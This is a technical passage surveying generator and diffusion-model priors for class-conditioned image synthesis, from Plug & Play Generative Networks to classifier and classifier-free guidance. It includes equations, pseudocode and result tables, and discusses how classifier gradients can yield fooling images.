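| MACO | Average magnitudes of a photograph collection | 23–28 seconds | Repeated textures |
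| Direct Ascent Synthesis | None | Seconds on one graphics processor | Stray text, overlaid scenes |
| VITAL | About 50 photographs of the class | About 40 seconds | Distorted layout |

These images are often good enough to show which colours, textures and parts a classifier responds to. Fel and colleagues prefer hand-designed constraints for this purpose because, with a learned prior, nobody can tell whether a detail comes from the classifier or the prior.

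VITAL has the strongest evidence that people can name its pictures without seeing the label, but it uses 50 photographs of the class, and someone who has those may not need another picture. Direct Ascent Synthesis is worth trying when the target is a text prompt, with a model other than CLIP used to check the results. None of these methods reliably puts the parts of an object in the right places.

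## Denoising autoencoders and image generators as learned priors

A network trained on photographs can learn regularities that no short formula describes, including where the parts of an object belong. Nguyen and colleagues tried several such networks as the prior in the three-weight update. They called the models Plug & Play Generative Networks (PPGNs) because a user can replace the classifier without retraining the prior. Their first model uses a denoising autoencoder for pixels. The later ones search the latent code of an image generator and differ in how they model a code's plausibility. Diffusion models have since surpassed all of them, but comparing the variants helps separate the denoiser's contribution from the generator's.

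### A denoiser for pixels

The pixel model, PPGN-x, has a small denoiser with four layers. The first is AlexNet's first convolutional layer, and the other three turn its output back into an image. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on ImageNet photographs. They set ε1 to 1 in the search, so the prior's part of the update, x + (R(x) − x), is simply R(x), and the whole rule becomes

x_(t+1) = R(x_t) + 100,000 ∂log p(y = c | x_t)/∂x_t + N(0, 25.6²)

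Each step replaces the image with its denoised copy, moves it towards the class, and adds as much noise as the denoiser was trained on.

The images became blurrier as the search went on and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. The blur probably comes from the denoiser's averaging at every step. The slow change is consistent with earlier findings that sampling chains mix faster in the higher layers of a network than among pixels.

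However, this was a weak test of pixel denoisers. Training lasted 25,000 batches of 64 images, or 1.6 million images, which is little more than one pass through ImageNet. The generator in the later models trained for a million batches, 40 times as many.

### Training a generator to invert a classifier

The alternative is to search the inputs of a network that generates images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, introduced this method for activation maximization and named it DGN-AM, after its deep generator network. The search changes a latent code h of 4,096 numbers, which the generator G turns into an image G(h).

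The generator, G, came from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. They trained it to reconstruct an image from the 4,096 numbers that AlexNet computes for that image in its first fully connected layer, fc6. If E is the part of AlexNet that computes these numbers, training leaves E fixed and adjusts G so that G(E(x)) resembles the photograph x.

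G begins with three fully connected layers of 4,096 units each. It arranges the third layer's output as 256 maps of 4 × 4 values. Six upconvolutional layers then enlarge these maps to an image of 256 × 256 pixels, each layer doubling the width and height. Three ordinary convolutional layers are interspersed among them.

The training loss has three terms. Writing h = E(x) for the code of a photograph x, it is

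L = a ‖G(h) − x‖² + b ‖C(G(h)) − C(x)‖² − c log D(G(h))

where a, b and c are fixed weights. The first term compares pixels. The second compares features, with C standing for AlexNet's activations at pool5, the end of its convolutional layers. The third is the adversarial loss from generative adversarial networks (GANs). D is a second network, the discriminator, which trains alongside G to tell photographs from generated images and returns the probability that an image is real.

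Dosovitskiy and Brox removed terms to see what each one does. With the pixel term alone, the reconstructions were blurred, because the code doesn't fix the exact position of every detail and averaging over the possible positions minimises the squared error. Adding the adversarial term made them sharp, but the objects were no longer those in the original photograph. Using the pixel and feature terms without the adversarial term gave very noisy results. Leaving out only the pixel term worked well, apart from artefacts at the borders and less stable training.

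The noise has the same cause as fooling images. Many unnatural images produce nearly the same features as a given photograph, so matching features does not ensure a natural picture. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured this on fc6, using a scale on which two unrelated photographs differ by 100 per cent on average. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstruction method, which searches for pixel values under a total variation penalty, left a feature error of 19 per cent and an image error of 80 per cent. The generator had a higher feature error, 48 per cent, but a lower image error, 55 per cent.

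### Searching the latent code

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the code that maximises

a(G(h)) − λ ‖h‖, with λ = 0.005

where a is the activation of the chosen unit, usually a class logit. After each step they clipped every number in the code to between 0 and three times its standard deviation over real photographs. This clipping improved the images substantially. G had trained only on the codes of photographs, so there is no reason to expect a natural picture from an extreme code.

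The gradient with respect to the code comes from backpropagating through the classifier and then through the generator. Let J be the table of derivatives that gives the effect of each number in the code on each pixel value. For a search on the log confidence,

∂log p(y = c | G(h))/∂h = Jᵀ ∂log p(y = c | x)/∂x

and a small step of size ε along this gradient changes the image by approximately

ε J Jᵀ ∂log p(y = c | x)/∂x

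The generator's derivatives appear twice, much as the weights do in a search over frequencies. Patterns that the generator can produce only faintly therefore grow very slowly, even when the classifier's gradient points strongly towards them. Static is usually one of these patterns. Changing one number in the code also alters many pixels together.

Reducing the search to 4,096 numbers would not prevent fooling images by itself. On small CIFAR images, Fort and colleagues needed fewer than 72 random directions to reach any class. If ImageNet classifiers are at all similar, 4,096 arbitrary directions would be plenty to find a fooling image. The advantage must come mainly from the kind of images that these particular directions produce.

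The resulting pictures had realistic colours and often showed a whole object, such as a single table lamp in the centre. Whether the object was whole depended on which layer the generator inverts. Codes from AlexNet's convolutional layers mostly produced repeated fragments, as pixel searches do, while codes from fully connected layers produced coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in a convolutional code describes only a small area, so the search has to fill in every area with no information about whether the picture should contain one robin or four. They add that convolutional codes are much longer, which may make the search harder.

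They chose the step size, number of steps and λ by random search, keeping the settings that gave the best-looking pictures. They had to judge the pictures by eye because, even with a generator, they found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was.

The main weakness of DGN-AM is that its images lack variety. Nearly all searches for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, produced a close-up of one plant on a green background, with small differences in angle and number of flowers. These images resembled the nine training photographs that most strongly activate the "cardoon" output, whereas randomly chosen photographs of cardoons are much more diverse.

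### Does the generator supply the realism?

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had inferred from the evolved images of 2014 that classifiers learn local features more than global structure. The coherent DGN-AM pictures suggested instead that a classifier's outputs capture whole objects, unless the generator was adding the structure itself.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three new classifiers, each on 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 were the ordinary ImageNet classes. The other 1,000 contained the same photographs, cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for one classifier, with their colour channels swapped for another, and blurred for the third. The researchers then used the original generator to make pictures for both halves. The pictures for the ordinary classes were coherent, sharp and naturally coloured, while those for the altered classes had cut-up objects, swapped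 colours or washed-out detail, depending on the classifier.

This shows that the generator doesn't force every picture into a natural form, but not that an ordinary classifier requires whole objects. If the classifier's output doesn't depend on layout, the search may keep the generator's usual layout, which is likely to be natural.

The same result also suggests that the generator offers only limited protection against fooling. If G can draw cut-up objects when a classifier scores them highly, it can presumably draw other unnatural things too.

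Some ordinary classes also gave poor pictures, such as patches of fur instead of a whole dog. Nguyen and colleagues traced part of this to the training photographs. For five such classes, they moved the photographs that showed a standard view of the whole object into a new class and retrained the classifier. Only 2 per cent of the school bus photographs and 3 per cent of the tabby cat photographs qualified. Pictures for the new classes then showed a whole bus with wheels and windows, and a cat standing and facing the viewer. If a picture shows only fur, the classifier may therefore need different training photographs, and a better prior might not help.

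They also compared generated pictures with the nearest training photographs of the same class, in pixels and in eight layers of AlexNet, and found no sign that the method was copying the photographs.

### Learning a prior for the code

DGN-AM has only a crude prior for the code, consisting of the clipping and the penalty on its length. Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with a learned one, using the same update as for pixels:

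h_(t+1) = h_t + ε1 (R_h(h_t) − h_t) + ε2 ∂log p(y = c | G(h_t))/∂h_t + N(0, ε3²)

Here R_h is an autoencoder for codes. If it is a good denoiser, R_h(h) − h points towards more plausible codes.

In PPGN-h, R_h is a separate denoising autoencoder with fully connected layers of 4,096, 2,048, 1,024, 500, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 units. It was trained on fc6 codes with noise of σ = 1, about a tenth of the mean activation. The sampling chain moved faster than PPGN-x's, but the images resembled DGN-AM's and were no better in quality or variety. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that this denoiser had modelled the codes poorly, and larger networks didn't help.

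Their next idea was to use the generator and the encoder together as the autoencoder. G turns a code into an image and E turns the image back into a code, so

R_h(h) = E(G(h))

This forces the reconstruction to pass through an image. To make the pair a proper denoising autoencoder, they retrained G with noise of σ = 1 on the pixels, 4 on the pool5 features and 1 on the fc6 code. They also added a fourth loss, ‖E(G(h)) − h‖², for reconstructing the code. During the search, they added the same noise in all three places. This model, Joint PPGN-h, moved between different images much faster than the earlier models and produced better pictures.

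Finally they took the noise and the fourth loss away, which left a generator with the original three losses. The result, Noiseless Joint PPGN-h, gave the best images of all, although it mixed slightly more slowly. The full search is

```
h ← random starting code
repeat 200 times:
    x ← G(h)                                     (draw the image)
    r ← E(x) − h                                 (encode it again)
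    g ← gradient of log p(y = c | x) in h        (back through classifier and G)
    h ← h + ε1 · r + ε2 · g + noise of s.d. ε3
return G(h)
```

The table lists the variants. For DGN-AM it gives the weights that Nguyen and colleagues used when they reran the method for comparison.

| Model | Search changes | Source of the prior term | ε1, ε2, ε3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Pixels | Four-layer denoiser | 1, 10⁵, 25.6 | Blurry, barely moves |
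| DGN-AM | Code | None | 0, 1, 10⁻¹⁷ | Realistic, little variety |
| PPGN-h | Code | Seven-layer denoiser | 10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻⁵ | Similar to DGN-AM |
| Joint PPGN-h | Code | E(G(h)), trained with noise | 10⁻⁵, 1, training noise in three places | Fastest mixing |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Code | E(G(h)), trained without noise | 10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷ | Best images |

The entries in the last column are judgements by eye. The published comparison shows chains for only two classes, "planetarium" and "kite" (the bird), so the order of the closer variants is uncertain.

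Nguyen and colleagues also tested the generator's losses by reconstructing real photographs from their codes, without any search. Removing the adversarial loss made the reconstructions blurrier. Matching features at pool5 gave better images than matching them at fc6, probably because fc6 represents an image more abstractly and leaves the detail unconstrained.

### Balancing the prior against the class

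The supplementary materials for *Plug & Play Generative Networks* show how the best variant behaves as ε1 changes. The chain starts from the code of a real planetarium photograph, and the other weights stay fixed. With ε1 = 0, the chain stays at one image. At 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, it moves from one planetarium to another. At 10⁻¹, the largest value, the prior overwhelms the class gradient, and the chain moves between generic images that contain no planetarium. Nguyen and colleagues chose 10⁻⁵ because it gave the best quality and variety for many classes.

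A second test varied the noise from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻¹⁷. More noise often made the images worse and did not reliably make the chain move faster. This serves as a control for the first test, because random noise should have worked about as well as the prior term if any disturbance of the code were enough to free the chain.

These weights are puzzlingly small, however. Two hundred steps with ε1 = 10⁻⁵ should move the code only about 0.2 per cent of the way from h to E(G(h)), and with ε1 = 10⁻¹¹ only two billionths of the way. It is hard to see how such small movements could lead to a different planetarium. The noise is smaller still. Adding 10⁻¹⁷ to the mean fc6 activation, which is about 10, changes nothing, even in double precision. One possible explanation is that the program rescaled each update to a fixed length. The prior term could then dominate the update whenever the class gradient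 became small, as it does at high confidence, but the printed rule contains no such rescaling. The weights will probably need retuning if they are reused.

### An autoencoder trained without noise

The success of the noiseless variant is a problem for the theory. The formula that turns a denoiser into a score assumes that the autoencoder learned to remove Gaussian noise. Alain and Bengio point out that without noise, the best reconstruction of an input is the input itself. R_h(h) − h would then be zero everywhere, even for absurd codes, and the prior would have no effect.

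E(G(h)) avoids this because it can't reproduce every code. Alain and Bengio expect any autoencoder to behave somewhat like a score estimator if noise or some other constraint stops it from simply copying its input. But such an autoencoder can leave very implausible values unchanged. Suppose a code has two numbers. In natural codes, the first varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is always zero. An autoencoder that keeps the first number and sets the second to zero reconstructs every natural code perfectly. Given (100, 5), it returns (100, 0). It removes the impossible 5 but leaves the 100, which the true score would pull strongly towards zero.

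There is some evidence that E(G(h)) corrects bad codes. Nguyen and colleagues added noise to the codes of real images and found that G still produced good images when the noise reached 20 per cent of the mean activation, although G had never been trained with noise. They suggest several reasons, including that fc6 features are abstract and that the adversarial loss may push many different codes towards the same realistic images.

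Other evidence suggests that E(G(h)) − h is a poor estimate of the score. A denoiser trained with little noise should hardly move the code of a real photograph. But Dosovitskiy and Brox measured a feature error of 48 per cent with a very similar generator and encoder, which means that one pass moves such a code about half the typical distance between the codes of two unrelated photographs. When they repeated the pass up to 20 times, the picture hardly changed. Much of the movement therefore seems to be reconstruction error in numbers that have little visible effect, and it is weak evidence of how plausible the code is.

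The comparison with DGN-AM is the clearest evidence that the prior term helps. According to Nguyen and colleagues, their rerun of DGN-AM differs from the noiseless variant only in lacking the learned prior on the code, and adding that prior made the chain move and produced more varied images. This supports E(G(h)) − h as a useful search direction, but not the claim that it works because it estimates the score, since PPGN-h, which had a genuine denoiser for the codes, gained almost nothing over DGN-AM.

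Most of the realism should be credited to the generator, since DGN-AM already produced realistic pictures with no learned prior on the code. Nguyen and colleagues also tried searching over pixels instead of the code, with the encoder and generator together serving as the denoiser. They report, without showing the images, that this worked better than PPGN-x but worse than Joint PPGN-h. If so, the generator helps even as a pixel denoiser, and searching its code helps further.

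Nguyen and colleagues offer two reasons for the generator's quality. The first is that the adversarial loss pushes its pictures towards real ones, while the reconstruction losses stop it from leaving out some kinds of image, a common fault in GANs. The second is that the labelled data used to train AlexNet may have made fc6 an especially meaningful code. They proposed testing the second reason with random features but did not do so.

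### Scores against photographs and another generator

Nguyen and colleagues measured the final model with tests from *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (Odena, Olah and Shlens, 2016). That paper introduced AC-GAN, whose generator takes a class label and random numbers as input. Its discriminator must judge whether each image is real and name its class. Odena and colleagues found that quality dropped as the number of classes grew, so they trained 100 separate AC-GANs on ten ImageNet classes each.

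Inception accuracy is the share of generated images that a separate classifier, an Inception network, assigns to the intended class. The Inception score uses the same classifier's confidences:

exp( average over images of Σ_y p(y|x) log [ p(y|x) / p(y) ] )

where p(y) is the average confidence in class y over all the generated images. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes, and with 1,000 classes it cannot exceed 1,000.

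To measure variety, Odena and colleagues used MS-SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look, on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged it over 100 random pairs of images within each class. The least varied class of ImageNet photographs averaged 0.25, so they counted the generated classes that scored below this.

| Images | Size | Inception accuracy (%) | Inception score | Average MS-SSIM | Classes below 0.25 |
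|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1 | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 |
| PPGN | 256 × 256 | 59.6 | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 |
| PPGN, reduced | 128 × 128 | 54.8 | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1 | – | – | 847 |

AlexNet guided the search, so the Inception network provides a partly independent check. In the 2014 experiments, GoogLeNet, an early Inception network, gave the intended label to only 17.3 per cent of the fooling images evolved for AlexNet. The Inception network's accuracy of 59.6 per cent on the PPGN images is well above that, which suggests that most of them did not merely exploit quirks of AlexNet. But both classifiers learned from the same photographs, and nobody asked people to identify what the images showed.

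PPGN and AC-GAN made images of different sizes, but this explains little of the gap in accuracy. PPGN images still scored 54.8 per cent when reduced to the smaller size, and Odena and colleagues measured 81 per cent accuracy on training photographs at both sizes.

PPGN did less well on variety. At equal size, 770 of its classes passed the test, compared with 847 for AC-GAN. Images that don't resemble their class can also differ a lot from one another, so AC-GAN's lead may not mean much. The comparison with photographs matters more. Nguyen and colleagues compared 60 random PPGN images of volcanoes with 60 random photographs of volcanoes and found the generated set much less diverse, even though it included snow-covered peaks, lava and night skies. PPGN's Inception score of 60.6 is also far below the 210.4 for real photographs.

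### Replacing the classifier

The same learned prior can work with different classifiers, which makes it more useful. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues attached their generator, trained only on ImageNet, to an AlexNet that classifies 205 types of scene from the MIT Places collection. The pictures were about as good as before, and PPGN later gave similar results for classes such as "alley" and "hotel room". The generator had never trained on these classes, although its ImageNet training photographs probably included streets and furniture in their backgrounds.

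Changing the architecture was harder. Image quality fell when the researchers replaced CaffeNet with GoogLeNet, and fell further with a 50-layer ResNet, even though both had been trained on ImageNet. The generator may work better with networks that resemble the one it inverts, or the gradient may degrade as it passes back through more layers. Either would be a problem for generating images from modern classifiers. Training a new generator for each architecture is possible but takes a lot of computation.

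The target can also be a unit inside the network. Nguyen and colleagues ran PPGN on a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that responds to faces. The resulting images showed human faces from several angles, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows looked like eye sockets. According to their 2019 survey, two groups of neuroscientists similarly used DGN-AM and PPGN to find images that excite neurons in living macaques.

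PPGN can also fill in missing parts of a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues removed a 100 × 100 pixel square and ran the search with the correct class as the target, copying the known pixels back into the image at every step. The new content usually made sense, as when the search completed a bird, but it often failed to line up with its surroundings. An extra penalty on mismatched pixels reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it. The fc6 code mostly describes the overall content of a picture, so the search has little control over fine detail.

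Fooling images reappeared when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with LRCN, a network that writes captions, and searched for images that LRCN would score highly for a chosen sentence. This often worked, and the pictures changed appropriately when the car in the sentence changed from red to blue. But the images were of lower quality than those generated for classes, and searches for people and giraffes failed. Some results were unrecognisable even though LRCN scored their captions highly.

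Nguyen and colleagues suggest that LRCN is itself easily fooled, that the gradients from 10 to 15 words may conflict, and that the chain of networks may be too deep. They attribute the trouble with people and giraffes to the generator, because neither is an ImageNet category. LRCN's input may also contribute, because it consists only of AlexNet's 1,000 class probabilities. None of those classes is a giraffe or a person, so LRCN can only identify them from the probabilities of other classes.

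The same captioning network, LRCN, also failed in another way. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a DGN-AM search for "A bird is sitting on a branch" that produced recognisable branches and trees but no bird. When they erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, LRCN still gave a caption with a bird in it. The network had apparently learned that branches go with birds. Weighting the prior more heavily would not have helped, because a picture of a bare branch is already plausible.

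## Diffusion models as priors, steered by a classifier

The denoiser in PPGN-x learned to remove one fixed amount of noise, so its output was reliable only for images with about that much noise. A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at many noise levels, from slight to pure noise, so it provides a usable prior at every stage of a search that starts from pure noise. The search also needs a signal for which class to draw. A classifier's gradient can provide that signal, but it can also lead the search to a fooling image.

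### A denoiser for every noise level

To make a training example, the program takes a photograph x_0, picks a noise level t at random and mixes the photograph with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √α_t x_0 + σ_t ε, where σ_t = √(1 − α_t)

The number α_t falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest, where x_t is practically pure noise. The network receives x_t and t, and learns to predict the noise with the smallest squared error. Its prediction, ε_θ(x_t, t), gives an estimate of the clean image,

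x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t

and an estimate of the score of images at that noise level,

∇ log p_t(x_t) ≈ −ε_θ(x_t, t) / σ_t

The second formula is the denoiser formula (R(x) − x)/σ² in another notation. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) describes sampling as similar to running Langevin dynamics on a sequence of distributions, each less noisy than the one before.

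Pure noise is a typical training input at the highest noise level, but it never was for a denoiser trained at a single, low noise level. In the two-class example, with means of +1 and −1 and a variance of 1, the score at noise level t is √α_t tanh(√α_t x) − x. At high noise, where α_t is 0.01, for example, the score is almost exactly −x, so it pulls every point towards the middle and hardly distinguishes the classes. The classes separate only as the noise falls. Similarly, in images, the early steps settle the broad layout and the later ones add detail.

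As with a single denoiser, a strong class gradient can still push x_t out of the region where the score is accurate.

### The guided step

Bayes' rule holds at each noise level, so the score of class y is the sum of two gradients:

∇ log p_t(x_t | y) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log p_t(y | x_t)

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, turned this into a practical method, classifier guidance. An unguided model draws the next, slightly less noisy image from a Gaussian whose mean μ and variance Σ come from the network's output. Near μ, the log confidence is roughly a linear function with gradient g. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function moves its mean by Σg and leaves its variance alone, so the guided step is

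x_(t−1) ~ N(μ + s Σ g, Σ)

where s is the guidance scale. The approximation improves as the number of steps grows, because Σ shrinks and the gradient changes less across the width of the Gaussian. The full procedure is

```
x ← Gaussian noise
for t = T, ..., 1:
    μ, Σ ← diffusion model's output for x at noise level t
    g ← gradient of log p(y = c | x, t) with respect to x
    x ← μ + s · Σ · g + noise of variance Σ
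return x
```

These are the three terms of the PPGN update, but a schedule now sets their sizes, and they all shrink as the image becomes cleaner. For samplers that add no noise between steps, Dhariwal and Nichol instead subtract σ_t g from the predicted noise.

### A classifier trained on noisy images

The classifier has to work on x_t, which is mostly noise for much of the sampling process. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained theirs on ImageNet pictures with the same kinds of noise as the diffusion model's inputs. The classifier's architecture is the first half of the diffusion network with a classification layer on top.

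In theory, s = 1 gives correct samples of the class. But in the first experiments, which used a diffusion model trained without labels, images generated at this scale did not look like the intended class, even though the classifier gave them a confidence of around 50 per cent in it. At larger scales, the confidence rose to nearly 100 per cent and the images looked like the class. For example, the images of a Pembroke Welsh corgi were unconvincing at a scale of 1 and much more consistent with the class at 10. Without a prior, giving the classifier more weight had mostly produced meaningless images that it classified with more confidence.

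The table gives their results for 256 × 256 ImageNet images. FID measures the distance between generated and real images in the feature space of an Inception network, and lower is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region of feature space that real images occupy, and recall is the share of real images that fall in the region that generated images occupy.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
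|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | None | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | None | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Guidance at a scale of 1 made the unlabelled model worse, while a scale of 10 improved it a great deal but reduced variety. The best FID came from guiding a model that already received the class label as an input, even though, by Bayes' rule, guiding the unlabelled model at a somewhat larger scale should have the same effect.

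Some part of the calculation must therefore be inaccurate, plausibly the classifier's gradient. In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) prove that a classifier's confidences can be almost perfect while its gradients remain wrong. They multiply the true probability by 1 + δ sin(nx), which adds a ripple of height δ. If δ = 1/n, the ripple's height approaches zero as n grows, but its slope, cos(nx), still oscillates between −1 and 1.

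They tested this with two classes in 50 dimensions. As n rose from 10 to 1,000, the error in the confidences (measured by KL divergence) fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.343. With a ripple of height 1/√n, the gradient's error grew from about 4 to about 300, even as the confidences became more accurate.

Sahu and colleagues also prove that if the classifier is as smooth as the true class probabilities, good confidences guarantee good gradients. They concede that typical deep networks may not meet all of their conditions. Because they built the ripples by hand, the experiment doesn't show how rough trained classifiers are, but it does mean that test accuracy is a poor way to choose a classifier for guidance.

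The other drawback is that hardly any published classifier works on heavily noisy images, which usually means training a new one. *Generative Models* adds that a classifier's fixed list of labels can't cover new concepts.

### Applying an ordinary classifier to the estimated clean image

Training-free guidance avoids the extra training. At each step it computes the clean-image estimate x̂_0, gives that to an ordinary classifier, and uses

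g = ∇ log p(y = c | x̂_0(x_t))

where the gradient is still with respect to x_t, so it passes back through the classifier and then through the diffusion model. Any scorer that works on clean images will do, including a face recogniser or a CLIP encoder.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, point out that many clean images could lie behind one noisy image. The correct p_t(y | x_t) is the classifier's average confidence over all of them, but training-free guidance uses the classifier's confidence in their average. Suppose x_t is equally likely to have come from an image of a dog, which the classifier labels "dog" with 98 per cent confidence, or an image of a house, for which its confidence in "dog" is zero. The correct value for "dog" is 49 per cent, but training-free guidance applies the classifier to a blend of the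 two images, and the result could be almost anything.

The error remains even with a perfect denoiser and classifier. In the two-class example at x_t = 0, the correct class gradient is √α_t, but training-free guidance gives √α_t (2 − α_t). This is nearly twice the correct value when the noise is heavy, and equals it when there is no noise.

An earlier method tried to fix this by sampling several possible clean images from a Gaussian around x̂_0 and averaging the results. Shen and colleagues argue that this works in one dimension but fails for images, because nearly all the samples lie on a thin shell around x̂_0, where there may be no plausible photographs.

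Passing the gradient through the diffusion model gives some protection. Shen and colleagues show that this multiplies the classifier's gradient by the covariance of the clean images that could have produced x_t, and by a factor set by the noise level. This removes from the step any pattern in which those images don't vary, so static should mostly disappear. A generator network filters the gradient in much the same way. But the diffusion model still lets through any pattern that plausible images contain, and a classifier may respond to such patterns even when the object is absent.

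### When the loss falls and the picture is wrong

Shen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on clean images to guide an ImageNet diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird", and recorded the classifier's loss at every step. For comparison, they computed the same loss on 100 training photographs of that class. The loss oscillated while the noise was heavy, then dropped quickly to a low level, both in a run that produced the bird and in one that did not. They attribute this to adversarial gradients, which lower the loss without moving the image towards the class. The failed picture is, in effect, a fooling image in which the diffusion model has kept everything natural except the subject.

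Their explanation of why noisy-image classifiers suffer less is that noise smooths a function. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L·d. Take any loss between 0 and C, however jagged, and average it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_t. The averaged loss is L-Lipschitz with

L = C √(2/π) / σ_t

so heavier noise means gentler slopes. The two-class example behaves this way. At x = 5 the perfect classifier for clean data is 99.995 per cent confident, while the perfect classifier for α_t = 0.01 is only 73 per cent confident, and its gradient can never exceed 0.2, compared with 2 for clean data.

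The bound shows that more noise makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the image, but it is too weak to rule out fooling. With C = 7 and σ_t = 0.5, L is about 11. A faint texture that changes each of 150,528 colour values by 0.01 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 3.9, so the bound allows the loss to change by 43, although its whole range is only 7. The bound also grows without limit as the noise fades, so it is no use in the last steps. Finally, the proposition assumes that the loss has an upper limit, but the usual loss, −log p(y|x), has none.

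More direct evidence comes from removing the diffusion model. Shen and colleagues started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps with each classifier alone, for the classes "cock" and "goldfinch". The classifier trained on noisy images, which was given a lower noise level as input at each step, produced pictures that resembled the birds. The ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable. A classifier trained against adversarial examples produced the most vivid pictures. The test covered only two classes and the pictures were judged by eye, but it repeated the original fooling experiment with a different classifier and got a different result.

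Rough gradients also make sampling slower. Shen and colleagues show that the error from taking finite steps grows with the Lipschitz constant of the combined step, so training-free guidance needs more steps to reach the same accuracy.

### Averaging over augmentations

If noise smooths the classifier, one could add noise to x̂_0 many times and average the gradients. For an image this would take an impractical number of copies. Shen and colleagues use random augmentations instead: shifts, changes of size and colour, and cut-out patches. With T_1 to T_K as the augmentations, the guidance becomes

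g = (1/K) Σ_k ∇ log p(y = c | T_k(x̂_0))

As with random shifts, a pattern that depends on one exact position or size then has little effect. In the same test without a diffusion model, averaging over ten augmentations brought out the birds' colours and shapes even with the ordinary ResNet-50.

In their full experiments, Shen and colleagues added the augmentations to an existing method called FreeDoM, together with an adaptive step size that takes longer steps where the gradient is small. For faces guided by a sketch, the mismatch with the sketch fell from 34.21 to 30.41 and FID from 52.18 to 41.26. For ImageNet pictures guided by a text prompt, the CLIP score rose from 25.9 to 27.7. They guided with one CLIP model and scored with a larger one, so that images that merely fooled the first would score lower. The published comparisons add the augmentations and the adaptive step size together,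 so they don't show how much the augmentations contributed. None of the methods could follow prompts that specified position with words such as "below".

The augmentations add little computing time because the diffusion model takes up most of each step. Ten of them raised the time per step from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds. Even so, Shen and colleagues write that adversarial gradients can't be removed entirely without training.

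FreeDoM and several similar methods also use a trick called time travel. After a guided step, the program adds fresh noise to return the image to its previous noise level, then repeats the step. The noise erases some of the classifier's changes, and repeating the step may let the diffusion model correct the rest. Each repetition takes as much computation as a full step.

Another remedy is to train the classifier on the kind of image it will have to judge. At heavy noise, the denoised estimate x̂_0 is a blurry average, unlike any photograph. *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) adds a random amount of noise to each training image, denoises it in a single step and keeps the label. Some of the resulting images no longer show their class; one dog, for example, looks like a building. Those images are also visibly poor, so the classifier can learn to be less confident about them. A ResNet-50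 trained this way had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images as one trained without the method (75.95 per cent, against 76.15). The paper reports that building on this idea improved the gradients of guidance classifiers and the generated images.

### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans had a more basic worry about classifier guidance. It follows a classifier's gradient, so one can read it as an adversarial attack on that classifier. FID and the Inception score are also computed with a classifier, so guidance might improve them simply by producing images that fool classifiers.

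Their alternative, classifier-free guidance, needs only a diffusion model that accepts a class label. During training, the program replaces the label with a blank one some of the time, so the same network learns to predict noise both with the label c and without it. Each sampling step runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = (1 + w) ε_θ(x_t, c) − w ε_θ(x_t)

Setting w = 0 gives the ordinary labelled model, and a larger w increases the label's effect on the image. Hiding the label in 10 or 20 per cent of training examples worked about equally well, and hiding it in 50 per cent worked worse.

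Ho and Salimans argue that this step cannot be interpreted as a gradient attack on an image classifier. The formula contains no classifier gradient, and the step is not the gradient of some other classifier either, because the outputs of an unconstrained network are generally not the gradient of any function. The method still improved FID and the Inception score, as classifier guidance does, so better scores do not require an attack.

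The argument is sound but limited, and the second reason is rather technical. With exact scores, the difference between the two predictions would be the gradient of the classifier that Bayes' rule gives from p(x|c)/p(x). In the two-class example, subtracting the overall score from the score of one class leaves exactly the perfect classifier's gradient. Perfect versions of the two methods would therefore take the same steps, so any advantage must come from the kinds of errors the real ones make. An ordinary classifier only has to learn what separates the classes, whereas both terms of classifier-free guidance come from a network that had to learn what whole images look like, which probably makes its errors less like fooling patterns.

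Too much guidance still distorts the images. The table shows results for 128 × 128 ImageNet pictures with 256 sampling steps.

| w | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

A score of 421 is twice the 210.4 that Nguyen and colleagues measured for real photographs, though those photographs were larger. The Inception network classifies these images more confidently than real ones. Ho and Salimans note that their strongly guided samples have saturated colours and less variety, so they are closer to caricatures of the class than to fooling images.

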